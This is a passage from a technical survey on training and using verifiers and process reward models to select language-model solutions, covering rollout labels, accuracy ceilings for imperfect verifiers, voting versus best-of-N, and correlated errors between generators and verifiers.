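Xiang and colleagues tested how much a PRM improves with more rollout data. They generated solutions with their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, ran 16 rollouts from every step, and trained PRMs on 500, 3,000 and 7,086 questions. The largest set contained 97,000 solutions. To test the PRMs' predictions, they compared them with estimates of each step's value in the test solutions, using 128 rollouts per step.

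The predictions became more accurate with more training questions. With 500 or 3,000 questions, improvement stopped about 30% of the way through a single pass over the data. The PRMs trained on more questions also chose better solutions in best-of-N, but even the best fell far short of a perfect verifier. With only three dataset sizes and one model, it is hard to tell whether more data would make up the difference. Even perfect predictions on this test would only mean that the PRM had learned to predict the completer's success rate.

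A fixed computing budget can be used to label more solutions or to run more rollouts on each. If the true success rate from some step is 50%, 16 rollouts will typically give an estimate between about 38% and 62%. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) varied this balance with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They found that covering more solutions worked better with a small budget, while running more rollouts from each point to reduce the noise worked better with a larger one.

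Setlur and colleagues also reject the idea that step labels should measure correctness. If the goal is to reach the right answer, they argue, the best label is progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}).$$

Here $s_h$ is the solution so far, $a_h$ is the next step, and $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance that a model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer after that step. A verifier trained to predict progress is called a process advantage verifier. In the bakery problem, the true but useless step "36 × 5 = 180" would get a progress score of zero or less.

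The prover should usually be a different model from the generator. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts and a very strong one succeeds wherever it starts, so a single step barely changes either one's success rate. Setlur and colleagues build suitable provers by giving the generator $K$ attempts and an answer key, which raises its success rate from $Q$ to $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a step raises $Q$ from 10% to 20%, a rise of 10 percentage points. With four attempts, the success rate goes from 34% to 59%, a rise of 25 points. With 32, it goes from 97% to nearly 100%, a rise of only about 3 points. In their experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter generator, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the generator itself.

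A hard "any of eight" label on a step tests whether the completer would solve the problem from there, given eight attempts and an answer key. Adding rollouts therefore makes the labeller stronger, and it can become too strong to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

On MATH, searching with a combination of progress and value scores was at least 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM. Some of that gain may come from searching step by step. But the combination also needed only about an eighth of the computation that the same kind of search needed with value scores alone, so the labels evidently contributed. These results don't show that progress scores detect errors well. Step B would still get a higher progress label than step A if it raised the completer's chances more.

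Better use of a few human labels can also make up for having less data. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier called ThinkPRM, which reasons at length about every step before judging it. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K, and kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which covered about 8,000 step labels.

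The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a discriminative PRM trained from the same base model on about 712,000 labels. Although trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM also led by 8% on a set of physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems.

This doesn't mean that 8,000 labels contain as much information as 712,000, because ThinkPRM also learned from the text of the critiques, which a larger model wrote, and its base model could already reason. Before training, the base models often tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The smallest model gained more than 70 F1 points from the 1,000 critiques. Training probably taught it mostly to finish its checks and give a verdict in the right format, since it seems unlikely that it learned that much mathematics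 from so few examples. The human labels were still important because they were used to filter the critiques, and Khalifa and colleagues found that this filtering was crucial to the result.

### Can a verifier be better than its labels?

It is tempting to think that a verifier trained on labels that are 80% accurate can be at most 80% accurate. This is wrong if the errors are random. Suppose that every label has a 20% chance of being flipped, whatever the step. Correct steps then get a "good" label 80% of the time and flawed steps get one 20% of the time. With enough data, a verifier trained to predict the labels will score correct steps near 0.8 and flawed ones near 0.2. It will rank every pair correctly, even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. (Tested against those same labels, it would seem to be only 80% accurate.)

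Systematic errors don't cancel this way. With eight rollouts, steps like A get a "good" label 57% of the time and steps like B 83%. More data of the same kind would only make the verifier score B above A more consistently.

Even so, a network learns a systematic error in its labels only if it can predict the error from the text, and sometimes the truth is easier to learn. This may have happened with Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model, whose predictions agreed more with human step labels than with the labels it was trained on.

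The Qwen team measured how often PRMs found the error in ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A PRM trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. One trained from the same base model on the Math-Shepherd labels found it 3.8% of the time. Rollout labels can hardly teach a PRM to find these errors. The last step counts as good whatever came before it, because the solution has already stated the right answer and there is nothing left to complete. Earlier flawed steps will often count as good too, since at least one attempt has already reached the right answer from them.

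With filtered labels, a verifier can outperform one of the models that labelled its data. The Qwen team used rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter judge to build the training data for the PRMs they released. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge itself scored 61.2. In the earlier comparison, the PRM trained on all of the judge's labels scored only 46.5. Filtering can't explain the whole improvement, because on the 860,000 solutions in that comparison, the PRM trained on filtered labels only matched the one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team doesn't isolate the other causes, but a larger and more varied training set probably helped.

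The best-known experiment on learning from a weaker labeller is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap the larger model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{labeller}}.$$

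If a labeller is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 70%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their labellers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, helped by an extra training term that let it keep confident answers that contradicted the labels. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also warned that the setup might overstate how well the method works, since GPT-4's pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, and human errors might be easier for it to imitate than those of a small model.

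Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a different limit in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, where the labels were reliable but covered only the easier problems in MATH (levels 1 to 3 out of 5). They tested whether verifiers trained on these labels could judge solutions to harder problems. They reached 52.5% on the 500-problem MATH test by using such a verifier to choose among 1,024 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter generator. This result is about how well training on correct labels generalizes to new problems, and it gives no reason to think that a verifier can judge solutions correctly when its training labels are wrong.

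The Qwen team's later comparison also tests this idea. The human labels in PRM800K cover only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them was the best of the four on both sets of olympiad problems. Its ability to accept correct solutions carried over better than its ability to find errors. It accepted 90.1% of correct solutions on MATH and 86.3% on Omni-MATH, but the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error fell from 48.0% to 29.8%.

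## Choosing among complete answers with an imperfect verifier

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep sampling solutions until it accepts one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions, drawing more samples can't raise accuracy beyond a certain limit.

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability $p$. The system throws rejected samples away, so the answer it finally returns is correct as often as any solution that the verifier accepts. That share is the verifier's precision:

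$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, and the generator solves a given problem 20% of the time. The system then returns a correct answer 18% of the time with one sample, 46% with five and 52% with ten. This rate stays below 53% however many samples are drawn, even though ten samples include a correct answer 89% of the time.

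The formula is easier to use with odds. Accepting a solution multiplies the odds that it is correct by TPR/FPR, here 4.5. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 87%. For the harder problem, cutting the FPR to 5% raises the ceiling from 53% to 82%, while raising the TPR to 100% raises it only to 56%. A low TPR mostly means drawing more samples, but extra sampling can't make up for a high FPR.

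### Easy problems, hard problems and the cost of a wrong answer

A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty, so the ceiling has to be an average of the ceilings for each problem. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too high. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. In their model, 58% of the tasks are easy, and the generator solves these 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results:

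| Samples allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 71.6% |

The ceiling is 72%, not the 84% that the average success rate of 55.9% would suggest. Most easy tasks pass on the first try, so the later samples go to hard tasks, where 63% of the programs that pass are wrong. Going from one sample to ten adds about 15 percentage points of correct answers and 17 of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to stop after two samples, even if sampling is free.

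### Weak generators and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues also measured these effects directly on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one. The team used these tests as the verifier. To decide which programs were correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and all generated at least 50 per MBPP task. In one typical failure, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

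The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. The relationship was close to linear and held across several families of models. Resampling can't make a weak model more accurate than its passing programs are, so the weak model can never match a stronger one that is right more often than that on its first attempt. In many cases, weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

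Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. This may be true, but their correlation isn't much evidence for it. The precision formula predicts the same trend even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often, since a weak model writes more wrong programs for each right one. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, the original tests had a precision below 90%.

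To find the best number of samples, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct answer a value of 1, each wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8, and no answer a value of 0. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At high enough penalties, it was best not to use the model at all. At a penalty of 0, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, so extra samples can't hurt. The Code Llama and Command models accumulated wrong answers more slowly than Llama 3.1 70B, so they could benefit from many more samples when the penalty was low. The team found no explanation for this difference.

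Later theory supports the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a version in which the TPR and FPR can vary between problems. It also proves that with $N$ samples, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $N$ times the average FPR, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. If the average FPR is 0.1%, the loss with ten samples is at most one percentage point. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that the gap between a sampling method's result and the best possible one depends on both the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold.

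The conclusion that a weak model can't match a strong one holds only when the verifier is fixed and the system treats all accepted answers alike. In the earlier table of 100 solutions, the verifier accepted 18 correct solutions and 16 wrong ones. The correct ones all give the same final answer, while the wrong ones probably give several different answers, so a vote among the accepted solutions would very likely select the correct answer. Voting is harder with programs because two correct programs can look completely different.

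### Picking the highest score

A system can also raise its threshold as it draws more samples, which is roughly what best-of-N does. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive how much this gains in an idealised case. Let $G_i$ be the true quality of sample $i$ and $P_i$ the verifier's score for it, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

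$$G_i = \rho P_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is normal noise with mean 0, independent of the scores. The system picks the sample $i^*$ with the highest score. Since that choice depends only on the scores, the noise in the chosen sample still averages 0, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}] = \rho \, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i P_i\right].$$

The expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws is about 1.54 for $N = 10$, 2.51 for $N = 100$ and 3.24 for $N = 1{,}000$. A perfect verifier would improve quality by that many standard deviations, and a verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality would improve it by half as much.

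Making up for a poor verifier takes many more samples. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 31 samples to match what a perfect verifier achieves with four. Reddy and Karmakar also give a rule of thumb, $N^{1/\rho^2}$, but it is accurate only for very large $N$. Here it gives 256 samples, about eight times too many.

This model has no ceiling because higher-scoring solutions are better on average. Real verifiers sometimes give their highest scores to wrong solutions, and then the formula can greatly overestimate the results. Reddy and Karmakar tested a simple learned verifier on programs in a small artificial language, where running a program shows how good it is. The correlation was about 0.50, but with 4,096 samples per problem, the verifier achieved only about 32% of what a perfect one would have. The formula also can't produce a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond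 about 400 samples, since the expected maximum always grows with $N$.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. When a language model judged real Python programs without running them, its scores correlated at only about 0.12 with test results. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs still achieved 74% of what a perfect verifier would have. The judge's scores were coarse and bunched together, which lowers the correlation more than it harms the ranking, and best-of-N uses only the ranking.

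Reddy and Karmakar therefore replaced the ordinary correlation with one based on ranks. The rank-based version predicted the judge's results with a median error of about 4%, although this was measured on only 21 problems. It worked less well in the artificial language, apparently because the verifier's errors there followed patterns in the programs that no single correlation can describe.

### The distance between coverage and selected accuracy

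In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between generating a right answer and choosing it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, then chose answers by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy.

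On many of these problems, at most 1% of the samples were correct. A majority vote will almost never choose such a rare answer. A verifier could, but it would have to be very precise. If 1% of the samples are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, only about 4% of the solutions it accepts will be correct.

Coverage may also exaggerate how much a better verifier could gain. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample but reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Many of those hits were probably lucky guesses, which a careful verifier should reject. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the right answer and found over 90% of it sound. But those solutions were for the easier GSM8K problems, so the check is weak evidence about rare correct answers on MATH.

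Repeated sampling looked much more successful with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But the same tests were used to select and grade the solutions, so any wrong solution that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues avoided this problem by grading with additional tests.

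### When majority voting wins

To beat a majority vote, a verifier has to agree with the majority when the majority is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier, trained on solutions from ten reasoning models to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The verifier judged 32 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter generator. The problems came from two years of the AIME mathematics competition, other mathematics questions from LiveBench, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

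| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32 scored lower than a plain vote on all three sets of mathematics problems and about the same on GPQA. With more samples, best-of-N levelled off on AIME and sometimes got worse, as it had for Cobbe and colleagues. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference of 5.8 percentage points in 2025 is fewer than two problems. The pattern across all the tests is stronger evidence than any single difference.

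Both methods that combined votes with scores did better than either alone. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that give the same answer. Pessimistic verification averages those scores instead, then subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

$$\text{score of answer } a = \bar r_a - \alpha \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}.$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average score, $n_a$ is the number of solutions that give answer $a$, and Montgomery and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With 32 samples, the formula subtracts 0.87 from the score of an answer that appears once and 0.08 from the score of one that appears 20 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single solution with a perfect score would therefore rank below an answer that 20 solutions share with an average score of 0.3.

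Best-of-N doesn't always lose to majority voting, since Lightman and colleagues' much larger PRM had easily beaten it on MATH. Montgomery and colleagues' verifier is only about a twentieth the size of its generator and gives one score per solution. Its main advantage is that it needs little computation. Scoring 32 AIME solutions took about 2% as much computation as writing them. A generative verifier called Heimdall needed more computation to check each solution once than the generator had needed to write it. For most practical compute budgets, it was better to use that computation to generate more samples and combine a vote with the small verifier's scores, but Heimdall did better when the budget was large enough for extra samples to add little.

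### Combining many weak verifiers

Several verifiers together can achieve higher precision than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and their errors are independent. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5. If the generator is right 20% of the time, an answer accepted by one verifier has a 53% chance of being correct, rising to 84% with two acceptances and 96% with three.

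Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use this principle in Weaver, a system first released in 2025. (By "generation-verification gap", they mean coverage minus selected accuracy.) Weaver combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Since some are much better than others, it needs to estimate how far to trust each one, and it does so with very few labelled answers:

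1. Convert every verifier's score into acceptance or rejection, and discard verifiers that seem uninformative.
2. Count how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same solution.
3. Estimate the overall share of correct solutions, $\pi$, from a labelled 1% of the questions.
4. Find the TPR ($t_i$) and FPR ($f_i$) of each verifier that best explain the counts, assuming that verifiers err independently: $\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ accept}) = \pi t_i t_j + (1-\pi) f_i f_j$.
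5. Use these rates to work out the probability that each solution is correct, and return the most probable one.

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 solutions per question on MATH, GPQA and two versions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its first solution was right 68.4% of the time on average, and majority voting raised this to 72.2%. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models gave only 69.1%, so adding verifiers isn't enough by itself. Weaver reached 87.7%, close to the 91.9% coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct solution) and slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with one attempt.

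Here a weaker model matched a stronger one through repeated sampling. This is consistent with the ceiling, which rises as the combined verifier accepts fewer wrong answers. But the result may be somewhat optimistic. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate models to questions grouped by the share of their samples that were correct. That share is unknown for new questions unless you already have the answers. The assumption that verifiers make independent errors is also wrong in practice. Gains shrank as the team added verifiers, partly because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions. Weaver did poorly on AIMO 2024, a difficult mathematics set where very few samples were correct.

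Running all 33 verifiers also takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The team trained and tested it on different questions from the same datasets, so it may not work as well on other kinds of questions.

### Getting more out of one verifier

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (July 2026) took the opposite approach and tried to get finer judgments from a single model without further training. A standard judge writes down one score, and often gives two solutions the same score. Their method instead averages 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. It repeats this several times for each of three criteria: whether the solution meets the requirements, whether the output is in the right form, and whether the logs show errors.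 A short tournament of pairwise comparisons then picks the winner.

One pair of attempts to speed up a database query shows the difference. Only one attempt had properly checked that the faster query gave the same results. Over 100 repetitions, a judge using a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and rated the two equally 88 times. With averaging over 20 levels, the correct attempt won 77 times and lost 23.

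Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among complete attempts at programming tasks from two benchmarks. For each long command-line task in Terminal-Bench V2, it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. For each real software issue in SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three attempted fixes, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

| System and test | Samples | One sample | Selected | Coverage | Share of the gain recovered |
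|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver, average of four tests | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last column shows the improvement from selection as a fraction of the improvement a perfect verifier would have made. The figures don't fairly compare the two systems, because choosing among short answers is very different from judging a long series of actions, which can't easily be put to a vote. The SWE-bench result is also weaker than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%. The verifier gained only 1.4 percentage points over always using that model's attempt, or about seven of the 500 issues.

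Repeating the evaluation helps only up to a point. On Terminal-Bench, going from one evaluation to 16 raised the share of pairs that the verifier ranked correctly from 74.7% to about 77.5%, with most of the improvement coming early. If the verifier consistently scores a wrong solution above a correct one, repeating the evaluation won't fix the error.

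## When the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator

Suppose a generator and a verifier can each solve 80 out of 100 problems, and the verifier checks every answer by solving the problem itself and comparing. How much this helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the verifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the problems, it solves 16 of the 20 that the generator got wrong, and so catches those errors. If both models make the same mistakes on the same 20 problems, the verifier catches none of them.

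| | Mistakes spread evenly | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TPR) | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Precision | 94% | 80% |

(The first column assumes that when both models fail, they give the same wrong answer. Otherwise the verifier catches even more.)

Both verifiers give 80 correct verdicts, but the second one is useless. A verifier much stronger than the generator can solve most of the problems the generator gets wrong, so shared mistakes matter less. When the two are about equally capable, average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether checking will help, because that depends on how often the verifier misses the generator's errors.

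### Why repeated checks stop helping

Suppose each check misses an error 40% of the time, and the system rejects a solution if any check finds an error. If eight checks are independent, the chance that all eight miss the error is $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007.

Now suppose that 30% of the generator's errors rest on a misconception that the verifier shares, such as a misremembered theorem, and that every check misses these. For a single check to miss 40% of errors overall, it must miss one in seven of the others. With $k$ checks, the miss rate is then

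$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^k.$$

| Checks | Miss rate, independent checks | Miss rate, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 30.03% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 30.00% |

Adding more checks never brings the second miss rate below 30%, and testing a single check would not reveal the difference. Extra checks also reject more correct solutions. If each check independently objects to 5% of them, eight checks together reject 34%.

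*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in models' rough estimates of quantities: a model's average error on each question, and the random error that remains after subtracting that average. Across four data sets, the total errors of two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for estimates from different models. The random errors were almost uncorrelated between estimates. Averaging many estimates from one model removes only the random error, which is about a tenth of the error variance when the correlation is 0.9.

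### Early failures were mostly false alarms

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The sample was only 200 questions, but after two rounds all four models were less accurate than at the start on every benchmark they were tested on. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%.

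When revising its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 76.7% with one response to 83.0% with nine, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles where a program can check every solution exactly. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks, and a "mystery" version disguises the names of the actions and objects. GPT-4 checked its own solution and revised it until it accepted one or ran out of attempts. For comparison, the program chose among 15 independent solutions.

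| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | GPT-4's TPR | GPT-4's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. GPT-4 accepted few wrong colourings, but the system failed because it kept rejecting correct ones and replacing them with worse ones. In Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognised most correct plans, checking its own work helped. These results show that GPT-4 was often a poor verifier, but they are weak evidence that it repeated its own mistakes when checking.

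### Checking within and across model families

Newer models more often have the opposite problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. It counted base models, which have had no further training, as separate families. The nine tasks were:

- Sudoku, 4-by-4 matrix multiplication, and 3SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds);
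- mathematics problems from GSM8K and AIME;
- questions on common sense, graduate-level science, and two groups of academic subjects from MMLU.

Each verifier reasoned about an answer before accepting or rejecting it. The main measure was verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Since hard problems have lower ceilings, a single verifier gain for a whole benchmark will usually overstate the benefit of sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. But across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from up to ten samples well enough to compare the pairs.

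Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family than the generator, smaller when both came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. More accurate models also had higher false positive rates when they judged their own solutions or those of other models in their family, but slightly lower rates on solutions from other families.

Some of this difference may have causes other than shared mistakes. When a strong model checks models from other families, the average includes many weak generators, which have more room to improve and probably make errors that are easier to spot. When it checks itself, the generator is strong. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from an equally strong verifier from another family.

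A second analysis measured the similarity of two models' solutions by converting the text into vectors and comparing their directions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and when the verifier and generator came from different model families, the gain from verification fell as similarity rose. This is consistent with the models making the same mistakes, but verifiers might also simply favor reasoning in a style similar to their own.

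Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking solutions from other model families, but it reduced how much they gained from checking their own. A more accurate generator has less room to improve, which would explain part of the decline, but not why the models' false positive rates on their own solutions also rose.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* suggests that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases is a crude measure, but the explanation is plausible, since a model that corrects the errors it can detect leaves mostly errors it can't. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the errors missed by the first check come from the shared misconception, so a second check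 misses 79% of them, compared with the 40% of errors that the first check missed.

The task mattered too. Sudoku, 3SAT and the two sets of mathematics problems gave larger gains than the knowledge questions.

### When a model's verdict on its own answer is informative

A model's judgment of its own answer can still contain information that its original probabilities did not. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small models choose the multiple-choice option with the highest average log-probability per token. Each model then rated whether its choice was true or false. Phalod measured how often a correct choice got a higher rating than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

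On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's original scores reached only 0.555, but its ratings reached 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667. Using the total log-probability instead of the average gave 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second pass. TinyLlama's ratings scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

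One would expect this contrast if self-checking catches slips but not misconceptions, though Phalod notes that the two benchmarks differ in other ways. The large gain on ARC-Challenge may also be partly due to how the models chose their answers. Selecting by average log-probability can favour an option that the model would not have picked if asked directly, and such an error should be easy to reject.

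In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shared mistakes more directly. Six open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

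Even when the proposed answer was hidden and a model answered the question again from scratch, it gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, 79% of the time.

A more specific check worked better. The model compared its answer with a rival one and wrote a neutral question about the visual detail that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model, shown neither answer, then described that detail, and the system kept the original answer only if the description supported it. Averaged over five datasets, ordinary self-verification accepted about 84% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones, while the new method accepted 62% and 40%. The new method is still a weak verifier, but it evidently drew on information that the same model didn't use when simply asked to check its answer.

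Medical images are probably a hard case for verifiers, because the answer often depends on seeing one detail and there is no chain of steps to check. Jin and colleagues found that verifiers accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

### Bringing in a different model

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others inflated the scores of less accurate models, because the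 key contained some of their mistakes.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

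Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of this, since several judges that correctly disagree with a bad label all count as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on weaker open models, which made so many errors of their own that bad labels would matter much less.

A common way to express the lost independence is the effective number of judges,

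$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

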